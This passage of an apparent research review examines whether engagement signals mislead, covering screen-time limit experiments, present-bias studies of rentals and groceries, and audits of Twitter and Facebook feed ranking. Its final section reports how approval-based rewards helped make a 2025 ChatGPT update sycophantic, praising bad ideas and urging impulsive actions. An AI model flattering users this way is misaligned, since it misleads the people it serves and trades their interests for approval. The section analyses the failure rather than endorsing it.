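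Separately, the researchers gave 60 per cent of participants a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app. Changes to a limit took effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Some participants could then extend the limit at once, others had to wait two, five or twenty minutes for more time, and the rest couldn't extend it at all.

The researchers neither required people to set limits nor rewarded them for it, but 89 per cent at some point set limits that would have reduced their earlier use, and 78 per cent still had such limits in the last three weeks of the study. Access to the tool cut use of the six apps by an average of 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. In the final week, the reduction was still 19 minutes a day.

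The limits people chose would have cut use across all their apps by 53 minutes a day if nobody had extended a limit. The limits also led participants to spend some of the time they saved elsewhere. They spent 12 more minutes a day on other apps, where they had been less likely to set limits, and by their own estimate about 4 more minutes a day using the six apps on other devices. The payments caused no clear shift to other apps. So the limits changed what people did on their phones more than they reduced total phone use. How much that helped depends on whether people preferred the other apps.

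### The price of a limit

Three weeks after handing out the limit tool, the researchers measured how much the people who had it valued it. Each person chose repeatedly between keeping the tool for three more weeks and giving it up for a payment, which fell from $20 to −$1. The payment at which they switched to keeping the tool showed how much it was worth to them. The average was $4.20, or 20 cents a day. About 58 per cent would forgo some money to keep the tool, and 20 per cent would forgo more than $10.

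This is money that people would turn down, which may differ from what they would spend of their own money. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told participants that a computer had picked "some participants" to receive what they chose in one randomly selected row. It had picked 0.2 per cent of the sample, or five people. The choices therefore had real stakes, but the sums were small and each participant had little chance of being picked.

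The sum is also small for the amount of time avoided. Cutting use by 22 minutes a day for three weeks avoids 7.7 hours, so $4.20 is about 55 cents an hour. But being willing to give up even a small sum for a limit is a sign of self-control problems.

Participants valued the payment scheme in a similar way, by choosing between it and fixed sums of up to $150. These choices give a measure of self-control. For example, a person who expects to cut her use by an hour a day and earn $50 gives up 20 hours of use, each worth between nothing and $2.50 to her. If the average is $1.25, she loses $25 of enjoyment, so the scheme is worth about $25 to her. If she prefers the scheme to a fixed $40, she must see some benefit in using her phone less, apart from the money.

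By this measure, Allcott and colleagues found signs of even larger self-control problems than the limits had suggested. When asked to explain their choices, 24 per cent of participants said they wanted to give themselves an incentive to use their phones less, even if it meant a smaller payment.

### Predicted and actual use

The experiment also tested how well people predict their own app use. Before each three-week period, the researchers told participants how much they had recently used the six apps and asked them to predict their use in the coming weeks. Participants could earn $1 or $5 if a randomly chosen prediction came within 15 minutes of their actual daily use.

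People who had neither payments nor limits underestimated their use over the next three weeks by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4 per cent. They did so in every survey, although their use was fairly steady and they had just seen how much they had recently used. This suggests that they were partly naive about their self-control. The underestimate was about a quarter of the 24 minutes a day by which the limits reduced use in their first three weeks. On that basis, Allcott and colleagues estimated that people underestimate temptation by about 25 per cent.

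The size of this error matters because, in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of browsing sessions, a feed can become harmful only if users misjudge their visits. People in this experiment foresaw most of their use, so they seem closer to the model's user who would leave than to its naive user who keeps coming back. However, people can predict their minutes correctly and still misjudge how they will feel about them afterwards, and some may have been off by much more than the average of 6 minutes.

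### From 24 minutes to 31 per cent

The limits reduced use by 16 per cent, about half of the headline estimate. The rest of that estimate comes from habit. If overuse today strengthens a habit that increases use later, permanently removing self-control problems would reduce use by more than a short experiment can show.

To estimate the long-run effect, Allcott and colleagues modelled a person's daily hours on the six apps as

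$$x_t = \frac{\xi + \gamma + \zeta s_t - p_t}{b}, \qquad s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t).$$

Here $\xi$ is the basic appeal of the apps, $p_t$ is the price of an hour (zero, unless someone is paying the person to stay away), and $b$ describes how quickly an extra hour loses its value as use increases. The stock of habit $s_t$ builds up with use and fades at a rate set by $\rho$, and $\zeta$ describes how strongly it increases the apps' appeal. Temptation, $\gamma$, is extra appeal, measured in dollars per hour, that a person feels only in the moment. If she could decide in advance, she would choose as though $\gamma$ were zero. Temptation has much the same effect as beta in the formula for present bias, but it makes the model easier to estimate.

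Each result of the experiment supplies one part of the model:

| Result of the experiment | What it implies in the model |
|---|---|
| Paying $2.50 an hour cut use by 55.9 minutes a day | $b$ = 2.68, so a price of $1 an hour cuts use by about 22 minutes |
| Limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day in their first three weeks | Temptation $\gamma$ is worth $1.09 an hour |
| People underestimated their use by 6.1 minutes a day | They fail to foresee $0.27 of that $1.09 |
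| The effect of the payments faded from 55.9 minutes to 19.2 and then 12.3 | An extra minute a day now adds 0.34 minutes a day in the next three weeks |

If temptation disappeared, use would fall by 24.3 minutes at first. The habit would then weaken, which would reduce use further and weaken the habit again. The total eventually settles at

$$\frac{24.3}{1 - \frac{\lambda\rho}{1-\rho}} \approx 48 \text{ minutes a day},$$

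where $\lambda = \zeta/b$ is the effect of the habit stock on use. The estimates are $\lambda = 1.15$ and $\rho = 0.299$, so the bottom of the fraction is about 0.51 and the initial effect nearly doubles. Forty-eight minutes is 31 per cent of 153.

About half of the 31 per cent is therefore a measured effect, and the other half is a projection. The projection assumes that habits respond to limits as they do to payments, and the experiment gives some reason to doubt this. According to the model, the effect of the limits should have grown from 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks to about 41 in the last three, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that habits may work differently under limits, or that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the tool, which would have hidden the weakening of the habit. If limits don't weaken the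 habit, the observed 16 per cent is the safer figure.

The estimate also assumes that the limits removed all temptation and did nothing else. Because people could extend many of the limits, some temptation probably remained, which would make the true effect larger than estimated. But a limit can also stop people from doing things they have good reason to do, such as looking up an address, and counting that as temptation would make the estimate too high. Most of the researchers' 19 alternative estimates were higher than 31 per cent. They all concern the long run, though, so they don't settle the doubt about habit.

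In their June 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song still attribute about a third of use to self-control problems and conclude that many people are addicted to social media. Participants vary widely around this average, with self-control problems adding less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent.

The brief also lists reasons for caution. The experiment took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when people were using their phones more, and before short videos became so common. Participants had chosen to take part and were younger and better educated than American adults in general, although adjusting for such differences raises the estimate. The surveys guided people through setting limits that matched their ideal use, and the researchers think offering the tool alone would have had less effect. The study included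 nobody under 18.

Allcott and colleagues estimate the harm from overuse at about $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that people would give up for the tool. Across 254 million American users, the harm comes to about $20.3 billion a year. They also cite estimates that individual platforms provide users with between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, so people can overuse a platform and still be much better off with it than without it.

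### Other experiments with limits and deactivation

An earlier, smaller experiment had similar results. Hoong (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Social Media*, tested a soft commitment device, which discourages use without a financial penalty. She recorded how much people actually used their phones, Facebook and Instagram, and her trial's registered design included asking them how much they expected to use them and how much they would prefer to. People used social media more than they had predicted and more than they wanted. The device reduced phone and Facebook use, and the drop in Facebook use lasted more than a month.

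Hoong also prompted some people in her experiment to review their Facebook privacy settings. They changed few settings but used Facebook less. Worries about privacy may explain this, or thinking about Facebook may be enough to make people cut back. In that case, part of a limit's effect could come from people thinking about their use while they set it. Allcott and colleagues' design partly controls for this, because people without limits also answered the same regular questions about their phone use and had an app that displayed their screen time.

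If people use social media too much by their own standards, we might expect them to be glad after using it less, and there is modest evidence that they are. In the 2020 experiment, both the payments and the limits brought people's use closer to what they called ideal and reduced complaints such as lost sleep and mindless use. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration and less distraction. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be due to chance. Neither clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

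Stopping completely had effects of a similar size. In a 2020 study, Allcott and colleagues report that a four-week break from Facebook raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. In a 2025 study, they report that an extra five weeks away from Facebook or Instagram raised a related index by about 0.05 standard deviations. They compare the 2020 result with the effects of psychological treatments such as self-help and individual therapy, which are roughly two and a half to four times as large. A break removes the use people valued along with the use they regretted, so the regretted use may do more harm than the small overall gain suggests.

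Limits may work better when people choose them for themselves. In a 35-day experiment from 2026 with 149 volunteers, reported by ScienceAlert, the 55 people who picked their own goals for reducing screen time cut their phone use more on average than the other participants. This fits the idea that limits help people carry out a plan they already have, though the groups were small.

In *From Distraction to Dedication*, Aksoy, Lusher and Carrell tested an app that rewards students at a large American public university for staying off their phones in class. Students who used it reported better focus and attendance but spent less time studying outside class. A restriction that works in one setting can have unwanted effects in another, much as the phone limits moved some use to other apps.

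People's interest in limits varies widely between studies. Acland and Chow (2025), in *Self-control and demand for commitment in online game playing*, found that about 25 per cent of players used voluntary limits on their playing time. Before Allcott and colleagues' experiment, only 5 per cent of their participants used an app to restrict their phones. *Your screen time app is keeping track*, an online experiment with 139 people, found that consumers preferred apps that track use to apps that block it, although they thought tracking was less effective. This was especially true of those most dependent on their phones.

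Self-control problems are common, yet few people look for help. Some may not know about the tools, or may find them too easy to get round. Allcott and colleagues also consider the possibility that the time people lose to temptation may not be worth much to them. Participants valued a large part of their use at less than $2.50 an hour, which suggests that they didn't feel strongly about how they spent that time.

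### Other reasons to want a limit

If people overused social media out of habit, with no present bias, that would explain why the payments had lasting effects but not why people used the limits. A habit, in the sense that past use makes future use more appealing, gives people no reason to restrict themselves, just as someone who swims every day because she is used to it has no reason to lock herself out of the pool.

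The case is different if the habit is an automatic response, such as opening Instagram in every spare minute. Someone with this habit might well want a limit even if she has no present bias. The experiment can't distinguish her from someone who does, because $\gamma$ covers any pull that people feel only in the moment. Both people use the app more than they would have chosen in advance, so both count towards the 31 per cent.

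Allcott and colleagues are now comparing the different delays for extending a limit, which may show how long temptation lasts. If a two-minute wait is enough for people to change their minds, tools could be much gentler than a full block. But a short wait both interrupts an automatic response and moves the reward out of the present, so it could work for either reason.

People might also stay on social media because everyone else does, a reason that doesn't involve self-control. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn et al., 2025) found that users value social media when they consider only their own use, but that its overall value turns negative after counting the effects on people who don't use it. Allcott and colleagues explain in their brief that someone may prefer that a platform didn't exist and still have good reason to use it, because leaving alone means missing out.

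This kind of trap can explain why people say they use social media too much, but it explains less well why they limit themselves. A user who stays only because her friends are there would like everyone to use the platform less, but a limit on her phone alone would make her miss out. If anything, traps make limits a poor measure of how many people are unhappy with their use, because people who would cut back if their friends did too don't set limits on their own.

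The two problems can also make each other worse. If one person's overuse gives her friends more reason to be online, their use goes up too, and their habits grow stronger. The 31 per cent estimate doesn't include this effect, because the model treats each person separately.

Demand for limits may also be a poor measure of self-control problems. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, showed that people sometimes take up commitment devices by mistake or because they think the experimenter wants them to. This is a serious problem for the price list, whose sums ran from $20 down to −$1. Someone who placed no value on the tool could overstate its value by much more than they could understate it, so careless answers would push the average up. The surveys also encouraged people to set limits, so participants could easily guess what the researchers hoped to see.

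Allcott and colleagues reply that Carrera and colleagues studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract, whereas their own participants lived with the limits for 12 weeks. They also cite the value people placed on the payment scheme, a method that Carrera and colleagues favour. The people who wanted limits most were also more likely to report symptoms of addiction and a wish to use their phones less, a pattern Carrera and colleagues did not find in their study.

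The 12 weeks of use are the most convincing part of this reply. A person might set a limit to be polite, but is less likely to put up with an app closing every evening for weeks after the last survey. Consistent answers are weaker evidence, because someone who wants to please a researcher may do so in every answer. These doubts make the $4.20 less certain than the 22 minutes.

### Feeling addicted and being addicted

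People may also overstate their addiction. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed a roughly representative sample of 380 American Instagram users. According to Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025), 18 per cent at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, but only 2 per cent had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson told Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that the share who are actually addicted is probably even smaller, since a professional would not diagnose everyone at risk.

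Anderson and Wood suspect that news coverage plays a part. They counted 4,383 articles in American news outlets from November 2021 to November 2024 that mentioned "social media addiction", and 50 that mentioned "social media habit". In a second sample of 824 users, those whom the researchers prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and the platform more.

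This seems to contradict Allcott and colleagues, who found that 41 per cent of their participants often or always experienced at least one component of more severe addiction, such as trying and failing to cut back. But clinicians look for a cluster of symptoms, which is a much stricter standard than one frequent symptom, and the questions covered phones in general. Most of the disagreement is about what to call addiction. A person can spend 40 minutes a day more on her phone than she planned to without coming close to a clinical diagnosis.

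Allcott and colleagues calculated the 31 per cent from recorded screen time and the effects of the payments and limits, so it doesn't depend on anyone feeling addicted. Together, the two studies suggest that people can overestimate how addicted they are while underestimating how long they will spend on their phones tomorrow.

Anderson and Wood's second result is harder to dismiss. If talk of addiction makes people feel less in control, it might also make them want limits more. In the 2020 experiment, participants answered questions about symptoms of addiction, such as feeling anxious without their phones, before the researchers offered them the tool. These questions could have increased the number who wanted the tool, but they wouldn't by themselves explain why participants' use fell and stayed down.

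### Overused apps and ranking algorithms

None of these experiments changed what the feeds showed. Participants with and without limits used the same apps with the usual ranking, so comparing the two groups measures the effect of the limits, not of the ranking.

The pattern of limits suggests that ranking isn't the whole explanation. People set the strictest limits on Facebook, where they would have cut 20 minutes a day, followed by web browsers at 10 minutes, YouTube at 8 and Instagram at 6. Browsers don't rank content themselves, though some of that time may have gone to sites with ranked feeds. Messaging was also among the things people most wanted to cut back on, along with games and video streaming. When Allcott and colleagues asked about daily life in general, exercise and saving for retirement came out as bigger problems than social media, though neither depends on a ranking algorithm.

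Ranking could still make the problem worse. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features from engaging ones. A feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment. A feature is engaging if people enjoy it enough that they would want to allow themselves more time for it. This distinction resembles the one between moreishness and span in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Allcott and colleagues call for more research to tell the two kinds of feature apart.

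One way to do this is to change the app without changing people's tools for self-control. *The Cost of Captured Attention*, by 190researchblog, describes a news app that Christina Timko and Maja Adena built for this purpose. They compared several designs, including a minimal version and one with game-like rewards, personalized algorithms and tailored notifications. A difference between those two versions would show the combined effect of the added features, but not how much of it came from personalization. To isolate the effect of ranking, an experiment has to offer people the same pool of posts in a different order and find out which order they would choose for themselves.

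## Do engagement-trained feeds show people what they would not choose on reflection?

An audit of Twitter suggests that engagement-trained feeds show people political posts they would not choose on reflection, but that this is not true of posts in general. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking algorithm picked for people in February 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts they followed. People wanted the algorithm's picks slightly more overall, but wanted its political picks less.

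An algorithm can make this mistake only if people's quick reactions differ from their considered choices. Researchers have measured that difference in settings much simpler than a feed.

### Films and groceries chosen in advance

People who rent DVDs by post decide which films to order days ahead, then decide which of them to watch on a given night. *Highbrow Films Gather Dust* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2009) compared the two decisions using records from Quickflix, an Australian rental company. For a flat monthly fee, customers on its most popular plan could keep three films at a time for as long as they liked. When a customer returned a film, Quickflix sent her the next available one from a list she had ranked. The records covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006.

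The researchers paid 145 Americans to rate a sample of films on how much they felt they should watch each one and how much they wanted to. They subtracted the want score from the should score, then used features such as genre and age to estimate this should-minus-want score for the rest of the catalogue. Customers kept a film about 2 per cent longer for each standard deviation increase in the score. By that estimate, the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary with the highest score, a day and a half longer than *Alien vs. Predator*.

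Customers were also more likely to return two films out of order when the film they had rented first had the higher should score. Across 11,964 pairs of films rented one after the other, customers returned the second film first 13.3 per cent of the time in such cases, compared with 11.3 per cent when the first film had the lower score. The true difference is probably larger, because in some pairs the customer must have watched the first film before the second arrived.

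Customers delayed serious films less as they gained experience with the service, which suggests that the delays had been a mistake they were learning to correct, rather than a sensible wait for the right mood. In a separate survey of 121 people who had returned films out of order, 64.5 per cent said the lighter film was more appealing at the time, and 31.4 per cent said they were saving the serious one for the right mood.

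This design can detect present bias because it compares a person's plan with her later choice. It can't fully rule out false expectations, since a customer who wrongly expects to feel like a documentary on Friday leaves the same record. Habit is a less likely explanation, because choosing one of three discs takes some thought. The customers ranked the films themselves, so the order of a feed can't explain the reversals. A company that learned from these lists would infer slightly more serious tastes than one that learned from what customers watched first. Streaming services mostly record immediate choices, because a film starts as soon as someone picks it.

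The same researchers found a weaker pattern in more than a million orders from a North American online grocer. In *I'll Have the Ice Cream Soon and the Vegetables Later* (2010), Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman compared orders that the same customers completed one to five days before delivery. Customers spent 2 per cent less for each extra day they ordered ahead. Between two and five days ahead, the share of the bill spent on fresh food also rose by 0.24 percentage points with each extra day, and the share spent on treats fell by 0.04. Ordering five days ahead instead of two would add about $1.10 of fresh food to an average order of $155.

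Next-day orders were about as healthy as orders for two days ahead, when they should have been the least healthy. Milkman and colleagues suggest that people ordering for tomorrow have particular meals in mind, and a survey of 230 people gave this some support. They also acknowledge that people may order early in the same circumstances in which they eat well anyway. The beta-delta formula for present bias doesn't predict the trend, because it applies the same extra discount to every future delivery. To explain the trend, impatience would have to fade gradually as the delivery date gets further away. The film study is better evidence of present bias, though the effect it found is modest.

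### Learning from rushed choices

On a feed, haste may matter more than timing, because people can react to dozens of posts in a few minutes. In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested whether hasty choices teach algorithms biases that slower choices would not. They studied people's favouritism towards their own group, because stereotypes and gut reactions work quickly and should affect rushed choices most.

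In their laboratory experiment, participants chose films that strangers had recommended. The researchers randomly gave each stranger a name that suggested either the participant's own group or another group, and they put some participants under time pressure. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when rushed. The researchers then trained a recommender algorithm on these choices. It ranked the other group's recommendations lower when trained on rushed choices than when trained on unrushed ones.

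This design isolates automatic responses well. Both the names and the time pressure were assigned at random, so differences in taste can't explain the result. In a trial registration also titled *Automating Automaticity*, Agan (2025) planned another such experiment with 1,600 white men. Half would see a countdown in milliseconds and half a countdown in minutes. The registration predates the experiment and gives no results.

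Agan and colleagues describe the problem with a simple model of clicks:

$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u(1 - b g)}}.$$

Here $u$ is what a post is worth to the user, $g$ is 1 if the post comes from another group and 0 if it comes from her own, and $b$ is her bias, which is larger when she acts quickly. Suppose a post is worth 2. If it comes from her own group, she clicks on it 88 per cent of the time. If it comes from another group, she clicks 86 per cent of the time when she is taking care ($b = 0.1$), but only 73 per cent of the time when she is in a hurry ($b = 0.5$). That is exactly how often she would click on a post from her own group worth half as much, so an algorithm that ranks by hurried clicks would treat the two posts as equals. (The formula makes sense only for posts she would be glad to see. If $u$ is negative, more bias makes her click more often.)

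The algorithm can also magnify a small bias, because it predicts clicks on a new post from average clicks on similar posts. Averaging removes much of the random variation that would hide the bias. For example, suppose posts from a user's own group have a click rate 1 percentage point higher on average. Click rates also vary from post to post, with a standard deviation of 1 point for reasons the algorithm can observe and 5 points for reasons it can't. If both kinds of variation follow a bell curve, a random own-group post has a higher actual click rate than a random post from another group about 56 per cent of the time, but a higher predicted click rate 76 per cent of the time.

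Because the algorithm pools data from many users, it can pass one user's bias on to another who doesn't share it. Posts near the top also get more clicks, so the algorithm's ranking influences the clicks it learns from. Agan and colleagues found some early signs of this effect in their data.

In an audit of Facebook in the United States and India, researchers asked users how much they wanted to see each of their friends' posts, and compared the answers with News Feed's ranking. The posts people wanted more did tend to rank higher. But in the United States, among posts that people wanted equally, News Feed ranked those from friends of another race lower. Posts from friends of the user's own race in the bottom quarter of users' preferences ranked nearly as high as posts from friends of another race in the quarter above. In India, News Feed showed a similar bias between Hindus and Muslims.

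People You May Know, the Facebook feature that suggests new friends, showed no detectable bias in either country. Agan and colleagues' theory predicts this, because users said they chose friends less automatically than they scrolled through posts. But the two algorithms also differ in other ways, so automatic behaviour may not have caused the difference in bias.

Users may also have exaggerated their interest in posts from other groups to avoid seeming prejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same exaggeration should have made People You May Know look biased too. This is a good reply unless people feel more pressure to be polite about friends' posts than about strangers they might befriend.

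### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users through an online platform for paid tasks. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, while covering the screen so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one, what emotions it expressed and how it made them feel. For political tweets, they also said how the tweet affected their view of each political side.

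The newest tweets serve as a baseline because people choose whom to follow, and someone whose feed is full of angry posts may follow angry people. Milli and colleagues recall a similar question about YouTube, where many people suspected that recommendations led viewers to extreme political channels. Later studies found that viewers often reached those channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, so some may have been looking for such videos.

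The table shows how the algorithm's picks differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations. None of these differences is likely to be due to chance.

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | not asked | +0.24 |
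| Reader's opinion of the other political side | not asked | −0.17 |

A gain of 0.06 from a personalized algorithm is small when the alternative, sorting tweets by time, doesn't try to predict what anyone likes. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than without it. With the algorithm, readers also felt more of every emotion in the survey, including happiness. The researchers had expected it to leave them happier and less angry, because they assumed Twitter would favour rankings that brought people back.

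The audit can detect automatic responses, because a question about each tweet makes people consider what they would otherwise react to without thinking. It may also detect present bias, because the question is about what people want to see when they use Twitter in general. A person who can't resist a political argument tonight can still say she would rather not see another tomorrow. The audit can't distinguish automatic responses from present bias. It also can't detect most false expectations, because people answered right after reading, before they could learn whether a tweet was true or how an evening of such tweets would leave them feeling.

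The algorithm also influences the baseline. People follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and authors may learn to write what it promotes. Both effects would make the newest tweets more like the algorithm's picks, so the audit may underestimate how much ranking changes what people see.

The survey answers also have limitations. Participants gave up nothing by saying they didn't want to see an angry tweet, and some may have said so because it seemed the respectable answer. Answering the same questions about roughly twenty tweets is also tiring, though the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. People in the screen-time experiment lived for weeks with the limits they had set, but participants in the audit never had to use the feed they said they wanted. The audit's participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

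### Ranking the same tweets by stated preference

Milli and colleagues used the answers to simulate a different feed. They scored each person's tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This feed was bound to contain more of what people said they wanted, so its other qualities are more informative. Compared with the tweets in Twitter's ranking, its tweets expressed more happiness and less anger, sadness and anxiety, and readers' own emotions differed in the same way. The feed also contained less partisan and hostile content.

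Almost all of the reduction in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other political side. The new feed also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side but about as many on the other side. So people can dislike hostile tweets in general and still want the ones that attack their opponents. Readers' opinions of the two sides weren't clearly different after reading the new feed than after reading Twitter's.

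This seems to conflict with Agan and colleagues' results on Facebook, where ranking by stated preference reduced exposure to people's own race or religion. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a deliberate preference, unlike the quick reactions that Agan and colleagues had in mind. Alternatively, people may be more willing to admit that they don't want to hear from the other party than to admit the same about another race. If so, the two groups of participants may differ more in what they were willing to say than in what they prefer.

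The simulation also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of them, so there may have been few polite tweets from the other side to promote. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and people didn't see more from their own side. With only three possible scores, many tweets tie, so this small change can affect much of the feed.

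### Learning from arguments

An algorithm that learns from people's behaviour may pick political posts they don't want because people reply to posts they object to. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They asked participants how much they cared about values such as caring for others, tradition and security, and used a language model to identify the values in the posts available to them. Then they measured whether the "For You" feed promoted posts that expressed each person's own values.

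They used a correlation that would be 1 if the ranking of a person's values exactly matched the ranking of those values in the posts, and −1 if it was reversed. The correlation averaged 0.30 for all the posts from accounts that people followed, but −0.15 for the posts that the algorithm tended to promote from those accounts. People had chosen accounts that suited their values, and the algorithm tended to pick the posts that suited those values less.

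Likes and reposts correlated with people's values, at between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the action and the party. Replies hardly did, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of the recorded actions, but code that Twitter published in 2023 gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If all other actions counted the same as a like, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight.

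Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that go against their values, the algorithm shows them more such posts, and they reply again. They haven't tested whether replies cause the mismatch, and their data on participants' own likes, reposts and replies cover only 961 actions by 149 people. In a second study, they again found a mismatch for Democrats (−0.20) but a slight match for Republicans (0.04), so the mismatch is well supported only for Democrats.

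Replies of this kind don't fit neatly into any of the four explanations for a misleading signal. Someone who corrects a false claim may think carefully before replying and be glad afterwards that she replied. Her choice involves no lapse or false expectation, but it is still a mistake for an algorithm to treat her reply as a reason to show her more such posts. This is a simple case of the inversion problem that Kleinberg et al. describe.

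A mismatch between a feed and people's values also doesn't prove that they would choose a different feed. Someone who cares most about helping others might still want to read about crime. Asking people what they want to see, as Milli and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

### The case for algorithmic ranking

Personalized ranking can also make people better off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) describes a large field experiment in which Donnelly and colleagues compared personalized rankings with showing everyone the same bestsellers. Personalization substantially increased consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it, though the gains were uneven.

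Economists usually estimate consumer surplus from people's choices. They assume that people choose what is good for them, so these estimates alone can't reveal any of the four sources of error. But the assumption is more reasonable for purchases than for reactions to posts, since spending money gives people a reason to stop and think. Donnelly and colleagues' result and the Twitter audit are therefore compatible. Personalization can help people find things they want, even if some of the signals that feeds learn from are misleading.

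It is also unclear whether a ranked feed does lasting harm. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues on how Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms affect people's feelings towards the other political side. They found no significant effect between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. The worse opinions that people reported right after reading a tweet may therefore fade. However, the experiment couldn't show how authors change what they write when a whole platform ranks by engagement. Political hostility is also only one possible harm, and people can regret time spent on Facebook without thinking worse of their political opponents.

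The extra time people spent on Twitter when it ranked their feeds is equally hard to interpret. They may have stayed because the tweets were better or because they found it harder to stop, and Kleinberg and colleagues' model of browsing shows that time alone can't show which. The audit's survey answers suggest that the algorithm slightly improved people's feeds outside politics, since people wanted its picks slightly more overall even though they wanted its political picks less.

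Removing some of the unwanted posts may not reduce a platform's engagement much. Milli and colleagues report that when Piccardi and colleagues moved posts strongly hostile to the other side lower in people's Twitter feeds, users liked and shared posts as much as before. But in Epstein and colleagues' study, likes and reposts were the actions that best matched people's values. If hostile posts mainly attract replies, moving them down the feed could reduce replies without changing likes and shares.

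## Do in-the-moment ratings mislead the training of AI assistants?

In-the-moment ratings can mislead the training of AI assistants. In April 2025 they probably helped make an update to ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days. But ratings also give developers information they can't easily get elsewhere, especially when users complain about a fault they can see. When ratings mislead, the evidence points more to people misjudging an answer than to people knowingly choosing what pleases them now over what would be better for them later.

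### How a reaction becomes a reward

The most direct signal is a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down on an answer. Developers can train a model to predict which answers get a thumbs-up and use its predictions as a reward. They can also ask users to choose between two answers, as in basic RLHF.

Most users never press a rating button, so developers also infer satisfaction from what people do next. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a small language model that scores an answer from the user's request and reaction, without seeing the answer. The score is 100 if the reaction suggests that the answer was exactly right, 80 if it was acceptable, 20 if it missed part of the request and 0 if it was wrong. If the reaction is unclear, as when the user says nothing, the model gives no score and the assistant learns nothing from that exchange.

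Return visits can count later, when a company decides which version to release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. During training, OpenAI combines many rewards, including ones for whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. Before a release, it tests the new version on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares versions by ratings, side-by-side choices and how people use them.

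Few people give feedback, so those who do have a large influence. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4 per cent contained written feedback, much of it as vague as "wrong". If pleased users rate an answer 8 per cent of the time and disappointed users 4 per cent of the time, an answer that pleases half its readers and disappoints the rest gets two thumbs-up for every thumbs-down.

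### Paid evaluators and users with a stake

Much of the feedback used to train early assistants came from paid evaluators, who compared answers to other people's questions. Developers now also train on material generated from written principles. But according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), human feedback remains central, and most feedback datasets record only short-term preferences.

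Who gives the feedback affects which mistakes it can contain. Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she was right to shout at her sister. A paid evaluator comparing two replies gets no comfort from the one that takes the user's side, and won't have to live with the quarrel afterwards. Present bias therefore can't explain why the evaluator prefers one reply, though it may make the evaluator hurry. The evaluator can still prefer the wrong reply because it sounds better.

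The user enjoys being told that she was right, though it may harm her later, so her ratings can reflect present bias. But she also knows things the evaluator doesn't, such as whether the code ran, whether the recipe suited her kitchen, and whether the assistant understood her question. Adding users' ratings to training therefore provides new information, but it also creates a new incentive for the assistant to flatter users.

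### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon complained that it praised almost anything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

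Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the instructions that guide the model in every conversation. The next day it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first public explanation, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

In its fuller account of 2 May, OpenAI wrote that the update included several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

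OpenAI gives no weights, but an invented example shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.8 and 0.9. If predicted approval has weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, the two totals are

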